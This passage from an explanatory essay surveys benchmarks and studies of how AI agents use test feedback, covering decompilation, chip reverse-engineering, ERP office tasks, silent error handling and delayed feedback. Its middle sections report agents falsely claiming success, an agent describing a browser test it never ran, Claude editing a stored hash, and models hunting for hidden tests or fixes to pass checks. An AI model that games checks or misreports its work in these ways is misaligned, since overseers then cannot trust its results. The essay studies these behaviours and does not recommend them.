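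Agents have now solved dozens of the programs, which settles part of the dispute by showing that the benchmark as a whole is possible. A few tasks may still be unfair, and they may put a perfect score out of reach. Vetto built its 50 tasks with additional checks for fairness.

Another complaint, in the discussion below the essay, is that some tests are labeled as ones the original program fails, about 10% of them in one case. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because the label marks tests that the benchmark discards when the original doesn't reliably pass them.

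The essay suggests letting the agent see some of the tests, or at least telling it how many it has failed. MirrorCode does roughly this, and keeps a third of the tests hidden to address the risk that the agent will memorise the answers.

### Eighteen circuits and every question allowed

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the same problem to computer hardware in November. The agent gets a simulated chip that it can operate only through its pins, by setting the inputs, advancing the clock and reading the outputs. It then has to submit a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) for a circuit that does the same thing. The outputs have to be right on every tick of the clock, so a correct result that arrives one tick late is an error.

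The 18 circuits include processors, an image decoder, a cipher and a motor controller. In the black-box setting, most pins are labeled only with numbers, and the agent has to work out what the chip is for. In the function-guided setting, it also gets a description of the chip's purpose and of each pin. Six models each made three attempts at each circuit in each setting, for a total of 648 trials, with six hours for each trial. The agent can send the chip any input sequence that appears in the hidden tests, so it can get every answer it needs by choosing the right inputs.

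In each setting, 51 of the 324 trials (15.7%) passed every test. A trial's score is the share of tests it passed, with longer tests counting for more. The average score was 28.3% in the black-box setting and 31.8% with the descriptions. That difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 8.4.

Of the 546 trials that failed at least one test across both settings, 288 scored zero and 258 passed some tests. Only 55, about one in ten, scored 0.9 or above, including 25 above 0.99. These near misses are the kind of result to expect when an agent has overlooked a rare case. Most of the other failed trials had larger problems. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recognised one chip as an accelerator for attention, a calculation that language models rely on, but still failed all 138 tests. In two of the submissions for that chip, the pin that announces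 a finished result never switched on, so no receiver would have accepted a result, and the agent could have found the fault without trying more unusual inputs.

Results also depended heavily on the model, although all six had the same access to the chips. GPT-6 Astra passed every test in 45 of its 108 trials and Opus 5.5 in 42, while the other four models did so in 15 of their 432 trials combined.

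Recognizing the type of circuit seems to have helped one agent, Astra, choose its experiments in a black-box trial. Astra held the input constant and saw one nonzero result for every 1,024 samples. A circuit that splits signals into their frequencies would produce this result, because a constant signal contains no oscillation. From this and the pattern of memory reads and writes, Astra identified a Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting signals this way. It then changed modes to find out how the chip scaled its results, and used arithmetic tests to find an unusual rounding rule. It also found that a burst of at least 512 samples starts a full set of outputs. The finished circuit passed all 101 tests.

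In the black-box setting, agents passed every test in 51 trials, and in all 51 they had recognised at least the general type of circuit. But they identified the exact type in 183 trials and passed every test in only 44 of those.

Repeated attempts often gave different results. In 43 combinations of model, circuit and setting, at least one of the three attempts passed every test, but in 20 of these another attempt failed. In three attempts at the Fourier transform, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 0, 101 and 83 of the 101 tests. The chip never changed, so the variation came from what the agent tried and built.

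### One request and one address

The clearest examples of missed questions come from a circuit that handles Ethernet network traffic. A device on a local network needs a neighbour's hardware address to send it data. It gets the address through the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), by asking which device has a given IP address. An inverse ARP request gives a hardware address and asks for the matching IP address.

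In one trial with the function descriptions, which mention ARP, Astra tried 12 ARP operation codes. It found that the chip returned its IP address when an inverse request contained the chip's own hardware address. Astra added this rule to its circuit, which then passed all 169 tests. In a black-box trial, Astra never sent an inverse request. Its circuit ignored such requests and failed the two tests that included them.

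The other trials give only weak evidence that the description made the difference. Two of Astra's three submissions with descriptions passed both of those tests, compared with one of three without, but its average score on the Ethernet circuit fell from 99.8% to 91.1% when it had the descriptions. The two trials do show that Astra could have learned the missing rule from the reference with a single request.

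Opus 5.5 passed all 169 Ethernet tests in five of its six trials. In the sixth, it missed a special address. Local networks use a range of IP addresses, and a message sent to the last address in the range usually goes to everyone on the network. Opus tested addresses near the edge of the range and correctly changed its circuit to broadcast only within that range. But it never tested 255.255.255.255, which also reaches everyone on the local network, whatever the range. Its circuit treated that address as a distant computer and tried to look up the gateway, the device that passes traffic on to other networks.

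This one omission caused 25 test failures, while the missing inverse request caused only two. These counts depended on how often the hidden tests happened to use each feature, so they are a poor measure of the size of each mistake. In all 25 failures, the first wrong output was on the same pin, which should have signalled that the chip was busy sending. Seeing even one of them would have given the agent a good clue.

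Random testing would hardly ever have found the address. There are about 4.3 billion possible IP addresses, so a million random tries would include that one about 0.02% of the time. Someone who knows networks would try it early because it is a standard special case. Opus presumably knew this too, since its other five circuits handled the address correctly, but in this trial it didn't use that knowledge to choose what to test.

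These examples come from a handful of trials, and the study didn't measure how much agents gain from choosing their own inputs. As Gou and colleagues say, measuring that would require a comparison with agents given a fixed set of inputs of the same size. The designs are also public, so a model may reproduce part of a circuit from its training data rather than discover it.

Choosing good tests would help less with the import job than with the chip. An agent can safely send a simulated chip any input, and the simulation will respond as the real chip would. The stand-in for the import job's service lacks the real service's traffic limit, so even if the agent thought to test forty simultaneous requests, the test would pass.

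### Programs built to mislead

An agent can also run the right check and draw the wrong conclusion from the result. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a February 2026 workshop study, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 challenges from hacking competitions. Each challenge is a program containing a secret string, which the agent has to find by analysing the program. The program checks each guess quickly and exactly, but a rejection doesn't show what the agent has misunderstood.

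The agents, which used the latest models of December 2025, had up to three attempts at each challenge. Each solved between 58% and 79% of the challenges, depending on the agent and its tools, and together they solved 88%. Some failures occurred because agents ran out of room for earlier findings or relied too much on patterns familiar from training. Two other weaknesses bear directly on how agents use feedback.

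The first is too much trust in a tool's output or in the agent's own early guess. One program contained a decoy, a function that never ran but appeared, in a decompiler's readable version of the program, to check the secret string. Several agents worked out the string that the decoy would accept and offered it as the solution. They could have run the program and checked whether it ever reached the function. In another challenge, the program used a cipher called XTEA but included numbers typical of other ciphers. In several runs, the agent settled on one of the wrong ciphers and tried to explain away the evidence against it.

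The second weakness is persisting with a plan that isn't working. On a program with deliberately tangled code, some agents used a method that follows every possible path through the program. The number of paths grew beyond what the method could handle, but some of these agents kept using it. Claude's repeated submissions in the decompilation benchmark similarly wasted good feedback.

More information didn't always help. Claude Code solved 15 challenges with a decompiler and 17 without one. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but in one case the logs show that the decompiler's readable version of the program hid details the agent needed, which were visible in the raw instructions.

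These programs were designed to be difficult, and the agents are now a year old. Newer models do far better on some tests of the same general skill. Astra, for example, had a near-perfect result on SRE-Bench within four attempts. But recent models still differ widely in this ability, and Claude Opus 5 scored only 12.5% on the same benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra's results also vary widely between kinds of task. It solves 88.0% of SRE-Bench on the first attempt but only 5.5% of ProgramBench. On SRE-Bench, the agent answers specific questions and can analyse the compiled code, while on ProgramBench it has to rebuild the whole program without looking inside. ProgramBench is therefore harder in several ways, one of which is that the agent must decide for itself which behaviours to ask about. Even so, Astra passes about 85% of the tests on the average program.

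## How failures escape the check

An agent can try an input that should expose its mistake and still see no error. The check may test something other than the task, or the code may discard the error before it reaches the agent. A language model may turn the error into a plausible report. Sometimes the agent passes the check without doing the work.

### An order from the wrong country

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents the office work of a fictional company set up in Odoo. Odoo is open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which companies use to keep their orders, stock, purchases and staff records in one place. In one task, a customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days and another needs 30 within ten, each on a fixed budget. The agent has to keep the company's gross margin at 25% or more and minimize purchasing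 costs, without raising the list price.

The agent wrote and ran its own code, with only a few examples of how Odoo stores data. Afterwards, a separate program compared the database with the correct result. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, followed company policy, found the cheapest plan and linked the new records to each other.

The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. Sonnet reliably scored above 80% on ten easy ones. On harder tasks, the agents first produced plans that worked but cost too much, and then began to break the rules. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. Odoo has a country field for each vendor, but the agent's code instead counted a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words.

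That code runs without an error. Odoo rejects a request with a wrong field name, but it doesn't compare purchases with the company's buying policy. So the agent had a fast, exact check on its code but none on the purchase. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong.

In another task, the agent had to scrap some LED boards with condensation damage. It assumed that wet boards must have come from a fridge and searched Odoo for a fridge location. The search worked correctly but found nothing, because no such location existed. The agent concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, when they were in the warehouse with all the others.

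Ivanov and colleagues don't count false reports of success, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts them for other tasks. In most parts of tau2-bench, a test with simulated customers, only the agent can change anything, and agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In the telecom part, where the customer can act too, they did so in 3%. One likely reason is that a customer whose phone still doesn't work will tell the agent.

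### Newer models in the same kind of office

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are now well behind the best models. In May 2026, two of the same researchers published *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), a larger Odoo test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks, the agents followed every rule in 25.9% of trials and found the best possible plan in 17.4%.

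Those averages include weaker models, and agents that had to click through Odoo's screens instead of writing code. When Opus 4.7 could write code, it solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 did better. But they still failed mostly by breaking rules, which Odoo doesn't report. When an agent followed all the rules, its plan was usually close to the best one. Some of the rules were in notes that the agent had to find, attached to vendor, customer and product records.

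The program that grades these tasks runs an average of about 123 checks on the database after each hard task. A company that wanted its agent to have the same feedback would have to write those checks itself.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper already public in November 2026, tested newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 420 tasks across seven business functions, including finance, procurement and human resources. One task asks the agent to find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state and a language model judges that the recorded interaction supports the expected outcome.

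Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tool set, the pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. The median was 83.8% for the simplest tasks and 56.6% for the most complex.

The second half of the check mattered a great deal. Every combination got the database right at least 73.6% of the time, even the one that passed only 22.6% of the tasks. A check on the database alone would therefore have missed at least 65% of that combination's failures. This is partly because some tasks are only requests for information, so an agent can leave the database correct by doing nothing. An older test of airline customer service had a similar flaw. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the test's tasks.

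### Errors that disappear inside the code

When an operation fails, a program usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Catching an exception is often sensible, for example to retry a request after a network fault. But code can also catch the exception and continue as if the operation had succeeded.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a function that saves data and returns the status "ok". If the save fails, the function logs a warning and still returns "ok". A test in which the save works will pass, and the rest of the program can't tell saved data from lost data. A made-up default value can also hide a failure. If the import job returned an empty list for every failed request, its report would show a customer with no records instead of an error.

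Parris checked whether AI-written code does this more often by scanning 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner found 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files, 42% more than the 185 in the human ones. It found more problems with background tasks in the human files, so it doesn't simply flag everything an agent writes.

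The result is suggestive at best. Parris designed the scanner around a suspicion about AI code, and some of the patterns it flags are deliberate and harmless. The files also weren't matched by purpose, though a payment system and a weekend project need very different error handling.

Someone can still find an error if the code writes it to a log. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 changes that agents proposed to 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents changed logging less often than people did, although they added more of it when they did change it. Explicit instructions about logging were rare, and agents failed to follow constructive ones 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logging.

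Even when a failure isn't silent, its error message can lose the information needed to locate the cause. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Other jobs had used up the free quota of the backup model provider, and the provider's reply included that explanation. One program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next didn't read the wrapped text, and a third kept only the number and its standard phrase. Each step seems reasonable by itself, but together they removed the provider's explanation.

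Checks can also fail silently. In the same system, the program that ran the automatic checks looked for the code for 67 of them in the wrong field of a file. It found nothing there and ran an empty instruction instead. An empty instruction never raises an exception, so all 67 checks passed every time for months.

### From one bad character to a "platform crisis"

Wu's system ran a nightly job that asked a language model to pick out notable signals from about 290 notes, then asked it to find connections between them. One night a malformed character cut a request short, and the receiving program returned error 400, the code for a bad request. A logging function printed the error messages to the same output the job used for its results, so the job saved them as if they were signals from the notes.

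The model then looked for connections, as the job required. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is the site where developers share AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest. It looked like normal output, whereas an empty digest would at least have looked odd.

In another of the 22 incidents, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design. The model replied that it had received the alert's follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

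The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code, and 827 other checks. All of them kept passing during most of the incidents. According to Wu, people reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test catches doesn't become a silent one. All the incidents come from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified them themselves.

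Some of the cases show why the tests missed them. One component looked for a file in three places, but in the running system the file was in none of them, and the component ran without it for five days. Its unit tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it, so the developer's wrong assumption was in both the code and the tests. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again.

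Bug reports about other agents suggest that Wu's experience isn't unusual. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read reports from four open-source projects and found 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. Of these, 108 were silent errors, 71 were crashes, and the other 76 were visible error messages, endless retries and hangs. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because users can report only the ones they notice.

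The mix of silent bugs and crashes varied a lot between projects. In Codex, 56 of 82 bugs were silent and two were crashes. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, 37 of 47 were crashes and five were silent. In one popular LangChain report, the harness crashed because the model answered with a greeting it couldn't interpret. The user finds out about a crash like that at once. A harness that accepts any fluent text will crash less and let more mistakes through, which may explain part of the difference. The projects also differ in age, users and models.

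In one Codex report, the agent told the user it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. This test never took place. The agent had no permission to use those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls.

Giving such reports to a second language model doesn't solve the problem. Advani tested whether five models, with five different prompts, could detect false claims of success. On tau2-bench, none scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The judges relied on confident closing language, which false claims also contain. A simple detector based on word counts scored 0.83.

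### Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success instead of the goal behind it. Claude did this when it changed the stored hash in the Snowboard Kids 2 project. Reward hacking is hard to measure in ordinary tasks because a pass an agent got by cheating can look just like a legitimate one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using programming problems with a deliberate mistake in the tests. Suppose the right answer for some input is 12 and the visible test expects 13. A correct program fails, and an agent can pass only by working around the test, for instance by adding a line that returns 13 for that input. The instructions forbid modifying, deleting or bypassing the tests, so any submission that passes is a cheat. The researchers ran 17 experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents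 based on six leading models.

The feedback in these experiments is excellent by most of the standards in this account. It is quick and consistent, and it identifies the test that failed, but it rejects every honest answer.

Models also look for shortcuts when the tests are sound. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the developers' own fix, then the files that store the history, then the whole disk for a newer version or the hidden tests. In an ordinary project, the history might well have contained the fix, and an agent that copied it would have passed.

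This behaviour became more common for a time as models improved. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares models on tasks that all of them appeared to pass and measures the share of those passes that broke the rules. On most of its five benchmarks, that share generally rose from one release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Differences in the models' access to project histories and the internet may explain some of the rise.

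A little arithmetic shows what this means for the idea that a fast check is enough. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability f. The agent stops at the first pass. The chance that the accepted attempt is right is then

p / (p + f)

If 10% of attempts are right (p) and 1% are wrong but pass the check (f), about 91% of accepted attempts are right. On a harder task with p at 0.5% and the same f, only a third are. A faster check gets the agent to an accepted answer sooner, but neither the speed of the check nor the number of attempts changes the share of accepted answers that are right. Thirty attempts at the harder task produce a pass about 36% of the time, and two thirds of those passes are wrong.

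The formula treats f as fixed, which is optimistic because detailed feedback can raise f as well as p. An agent that knows which test failed, and what value the test expected, can write code that works only for that value. Byte comparison works so well in decompilation because f is close to zero, provided that the agent can't edit the reference. A fast check with a larger f needs a second check that the agent can't see or change.

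### What stronger models fix

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests how well agents do when nobody tells them about their mistakes. It uses the histories of 140 Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 consecutive change requests. The agent starts a new conversation for each request and works on the code left from earlier requests. Hidden tests grade every request, but the agent never learns the result.

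Agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request. To catch this, the agent would have had to think of testing that part of the program, much as it has to think of trying an unusual input.

The ten models completed about 95% of requests when each was given separately. At that rate, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the experiment, the agents got through 39% of chains without a miss or broken test. Another 12% had mistakes but passed every test by the end, which brought the average pass rate to 51%.

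Better models help. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39% of the chains, and Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67%. The failure rate fell by almost half with no improvement in feedback, which suggests that feedback is not the only factor.

Opus 5.5 still had trouble with the mistakes it did make. It completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was failing, and 78.1% when three or more were. It repaired 30% of newly failing tests during the next request without any message, and 60% after a single message that verification had failed, with no details. For Opus 4.8, the same message raised repairs from 22% to 36%, so the stronger model gained more from the feedback, at least on this measure. Restarting on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the message itself.

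Another model can't reliably supply that message. Cuadron and Gupta asked all ten models to review finished code, half of which was wrong. The models judged it correctly 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

How much a better model helps depends on whether it can get the missing information. In the Odoo task, every vendor had a country field, and a more careful model would have read it. A better model should also write fewer functions that return "ok" after a failure and be less likely to mistake a list of 400 errors for something else. These are mistakes in judgement, and each generation of models makes fewer of them.

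An agent can't use judgement to recover information that other software has discarded. A model that receives only "502: Bad Gateway" may infer that a quota has run out, but it can't confirm this unless it can query the provider or read the original reply. The import job's empty replies pose the same problem. The system's operators have to preserve the cause of an error, keep diagnostic messages out of the data and label alerts as alerts. Wu's most important repair to the nightly job was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate output. The harness could also have exposed the invented browser test automatically by comparing the agent's account with the harness's list of tool calls.

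Greater capability alone doesn't stop reward hacking, since a better programmer also finds more ways to cheat on a test. Training can make a model less inclined to cheat, and the surrounding system can make cheating harder by putting the tests and the reference out of the model's reach. The import job may lack that protection, because an agent that can edit the job's code can probably also edit the lines that decide which imports count as correct.

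## Why a falling success rate hides its cause

Suppose the agent doesn't change the import job's counting rules, and the morning report accurately shows a success rate of 92% instead of 95%. Each lost record was a silent failure, but the lower rate shows that something went wrong. It gives little information about where the error is.

Five of every eight failures are old problems, such as malformed dates, so an agent that opens one failed import at random will probably find an old problem. If it opens three, the chance that all three are old problems is still 24%. It may then repair the dates and see the success rate climb back to 95% or higher, while throttling still loses 3% of the records.

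### What twenty requests can show

The agent could run a quick test by sending 20 requests under the same conditions as the nightly run. With a success rate of 92%, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.92^20, or about 19%. Before the fall, when the rate was 95%, the chance was 0.95^20, or about 36%.

So 20 successes in a row are only weak evidence that the job is healthy. An agent that started out 50% sure of the job's health should now be only about 66% sure. A test with at least one failure is even weaker evidence that something is wrong, since a healthy job produces such a test 64% of the time. In decompilation, by contrast, a single comparison shows whether an attempt worked.

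To find out how many requests would be enough, statisticians use a sample-size formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of requests the agent needs for each version of the job, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With a = 1.96, two equally good versions will look different 5% of the time, and with b = 0.84, the test will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power).

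For a fall from 95% to 92%, the formula gives about 1,050 requests per version. For a fall from 95% to 80%, it gives about 70. Small differences are expensive to detect because the formula squares the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of requests. (If a long record already establishes the old rate, the agent has to test only the new version, and a little under 500 requests will do.)

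The nightly run is much bigger than that. If each reply takes two seconds, four requests at a time for ten hours come to 72,000 imports, and by the formula, chance can't explain a three-point fall across so many. But the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success every night, when one night may bring a batch of badly formatted records and another an outage at the service.

Suppose the nightly rate varies for such reasons with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The agent would then need about four nights before the change and four after it to detect a three-point fall with the same reliability, and more customers per night wouldn't reduce that number.

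Noise also makes useless repairs seem to work. At the 5% significance level, a change that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement. If the agent tries 20 such changes and tests each one separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like an improvement. The agent may keep that change and stop looking for the real cause.

### A fault that disappears during the test

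The 19% figure assumed that the agent tests the job at full load. An agent debugging the job is more likely to rerun one failed import in isolation, where the details are easy to see, and there the import will succeed.

If each reply takes two seconds, sending one request at a time produces half a request per second, four at a time produces two, and forty at a time produces twenty. If the service's limit is between two and twenty requests per second, neither a single request nor the old version of the job will reach it. The agent can't find the fault by examining requests individually, because the fault isn't in any one of them.

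The rerun is also misleading. When the agent sends twenty requests one after another, all twenty succeed in about 36% of runs, the same rate as before the fall, because the throttling is gone and only the old problems remain. The agent could repeat this test thousands of times and correctly become very sure that the job works at low load. It might then conclude that temporary network trouble caused the failures, since that would explain why each one disappears on a second try.

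More samples therefore help only if the agent takes them under the conditions that cause the fault. To do that, it would have to send forty requests at once, which loses records and may get the company banned.

### Six changes in play at once

Delay adds a different problem. Suppose the import job now runs all day, and the agent adjusts it once an hour, perhaps by changing how long it waits for a reply or how often it retries. Each change affects the success rate six hours later, when other systems have processed the records. At 5:30 p.m., the agent hasn't seen the effect of any of the six changes it made from noon to 5 p.m.

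The success rate drops at six o'clock. The agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the drop, a problem researchers call credit assignment. (They also use the term for a related problem in training, where one reward has to guide the learning of a long series of actions.) If the delay is always exactly six hours, the agent can trace the drop to the change it made at noon. If the delay can be anything from four to eight hours, any of the five changes it made from ten to two o'clock could be the cause.

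The agent could undo half of the suspected changes, wait for the effect, and repeat with the half that contains the bad one. Finding one bad change among six takes up to three rounds. Three rounds might take a minute in decompilation, but here they take 18 hours, even if every reading is clear enough to trust. The agent could also avoid this search by waiting six hours after each change, but then it could make only four changes a day instead of 24.

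Changes can also do harm only when combined. Sending more requests at once might be safe on its own, as might retrying sooner, but doing both could exceed the service's limit. Undoing either change would then restore the success rate, and the agent would conclude that the one it undid was the sole cause.

### How a late correction overshoots

An agent can also overreact to delayed feedback, even when it knows exactly what each action does. Suppose it wants 200 servers and has 100. Every hour, it checks the server count on a status page and orders half the shortfall. New servers start within the hour, but the page is always six hours out of date.

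For the first seven readings the page shows 100 servers, so the agent orders 50 more each time. It reaches its target of 200 after two hours, but the page still shows 100, so it keeps ordering and has 450 after seven hours. The number peaks at 475. By then the page has begun to show more than 200, and the agent starts to shut servers down, again using old counts. After 14 hours it is back to 100, and an hour later the rule gives a negative number of servers.

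The rule the agent follows is

x(t+1) = x(t) + g · (target − x(t−d))

where x is the number of servers, t is the hour, d is the delay and g is the share of the visible shortfall that the agent corrects at each step. The swings die out only if g is greater than zero and less than

2 · sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

With no delay the limit is 2, so the agent could overcorrect by half each time and still settle on the target. A one-step delay lowers the limit to 1, and a six-step delay lowers it to about 0.24, less than half of the 0.5 in the example.

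The limit follows from a calculation. Let e be the distance from the target, so that e(t+1) = e(t) − g · e(t−d). If each step multiplies e by the same complex number z, then z^d · (1 − z) = g. At the boundary between shrinking and growing swings, z has size 1 and rotates by an angle θ at each step. The size of 1 − z is then 2 · sin(θ/2), so g = 2 · sin(θ/2). Because g is a positive real number, the angles of z^d and 1 − z must cancel, which first happens at θ = π/(2d + 1). A full swing up and down at this boundary takes 4d + 2 steps, or 26 hours with a six-hour delay.

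A more cautious agent does better. If it corrects only a tenth of the shortfall each hour, the number of servers rises to about 216 and then settles, staying within ten of the target after 24 hours. Without the delay, though, the original agent would have got that close in four hours. With a delay, the agent must either correct slowly or overshoot, and correcting slowly lets any real fault that occurs in the meantime do more damage.

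In the server example, the agent could correct for the delay by keeping a list of the orders it has placed since the page's count and adding them to that count. It would then know how many servers it really has. It can't do this so easily with the import job, because it knows which changes are pending but not how each will affect the success rate.

### People in the beer game

People often fail to keep that list. Jay Forrester at MIT devised the beer distribution game partly to show how hard it is to make rational decisions with delayed feedback, according to *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide only how much beer to order from the next company up the chain or, in the factory's case, how much to brew. Unsold beer and unfilled orders both cost them money.

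Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. Orders and beer both take time to arrive. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 48-week version of the game that starts in balance, with 12 kegs in each player's stock and four kegs at every stage of the pipeline.

A small rise in demand is enough to disrupt the beer supply chain. The retailer runs low and orders extra beer. None has arrived by the following week, so the retailer orders extra again. The wholesaler mistakes these inflated orders for real demand and orders even more. Eventually all the beer arrives and everyone stops ordering. Orders swing most at the factory, which is furthest from the customers, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect.

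John Sterman reproduced these swings in a controlled experiment in 1989 and traced them to players who didn't fully count the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Such swings can also have ordinary business causes, such as companies ordering in large batches or stocking up when prices are low. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes how Croson and Donohue removed these causes in a later experiment. Prices were constant, nobody had to order in batches, the factory never had to ration its beer, and every player knew the distribution of customer demand. The swings remained, partly because players still didn't fully count the beer on its way.

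This is stronger evidence about delay than a comparison of two different jobs, because the players knew how demand behaved and could have calculated what was on its way. In another treatment, Croson and Donohue let the players see everyone's stock, which reduced the swings but didn't get rid of them.

### Language models in the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language models in all four roles. They compared the models' costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes, who had played under the same conditions.

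An older model, GPT-4o mini, incurred about twice the students' costs. Without special help, GPT-5 mini incurred 33% less than the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, incurred 77% less. The delays were the same for all of them, so better models cope better with late feedback, or at least with this game. None of these models was near the frontier by late 2026, and the newest ones may do better still.

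The averages hide wide variation between runs. Over 30 runs of the same 25-week game, with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. Qwen's orders varied little at the retailer but a lot at the factory, and at each company the runs drifted further apart over the weeks. A slightly larger order in an early week changes the stock the agent sees later, which changes its next order, and so on. The agents received cost feedback throughout, but their decisions didn't become more consistent with practice.

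If this variation came only from randomness in the model's answers, voting should reduce it. Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the runs varied as much as before. They conclude that the models have no stable rule for managing stock and overreact to backlogs or neglect beer already on its way. Voting doesn't correct such mistakes when every copy of the model makes them.

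Better information had mixed effects. When the agents could see the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. But showing them how much beer was in the pipeline, which players tend to forget, helped little and often made the swings worse. This weakens the claim that agents mainly need better feedback, because these agents had the pipeline figure and still didn't use it well.

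A cap on spending worked better for GPT-5 mini, lowering its costs by 25%. The cap limits how strongly the agent can react to a shortage, much as a smaller g does in the server example, without giving the agent any new information.

### Living with earlier decisions

In the beer game the effects of an early mistake eventually fade, but in software the agent may have to build on the mistake. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent has to extend its earlier code to meet a new requirement. It doesn't see the earlier conversation, the tests or the test results.

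One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes rules for Python throughout its first version, it passes the first checkpoint with no sign that this was a poor choice, then faces a major rewrite at the second and another at the fifth.

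The benchmark has three main scores. A checkpoint counts towards the strict score only if the program passes every test, including all those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests and requires the program to pass all the tests for the new checkpoint. The core score requires only the tests of behaviour that the new instructions explicitly mention or show. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had these results in late November 2026:

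| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

The difference between the isolated and strict scores shows how often a checkpoint fails only because of earlier work. Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. It may have broken a feature that used to work, or it may never have built the feature correctly. In either case it received no error signal, and the strict score counts the same mistake again at every later checkpoint until the agent happens to fix it.

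Even on the isolated scores, which leave out the earlier tests, the best models fail about two thirds of the checkpoints, mostly because they miss cases that the instructions don't spell out. This is a coverage problem, like the untested inputs in ProgramBench, and it would exist without any delay.

Early choices also seem to make later work harder. Across the 15 models in the original study, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and had nearly identical code for each of seven options. But the pass rate on the hidden functionality tests fell by only five points, and later requirements may themselves be harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some agents clean code at the same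 checkpoint and letting others continue with their own.

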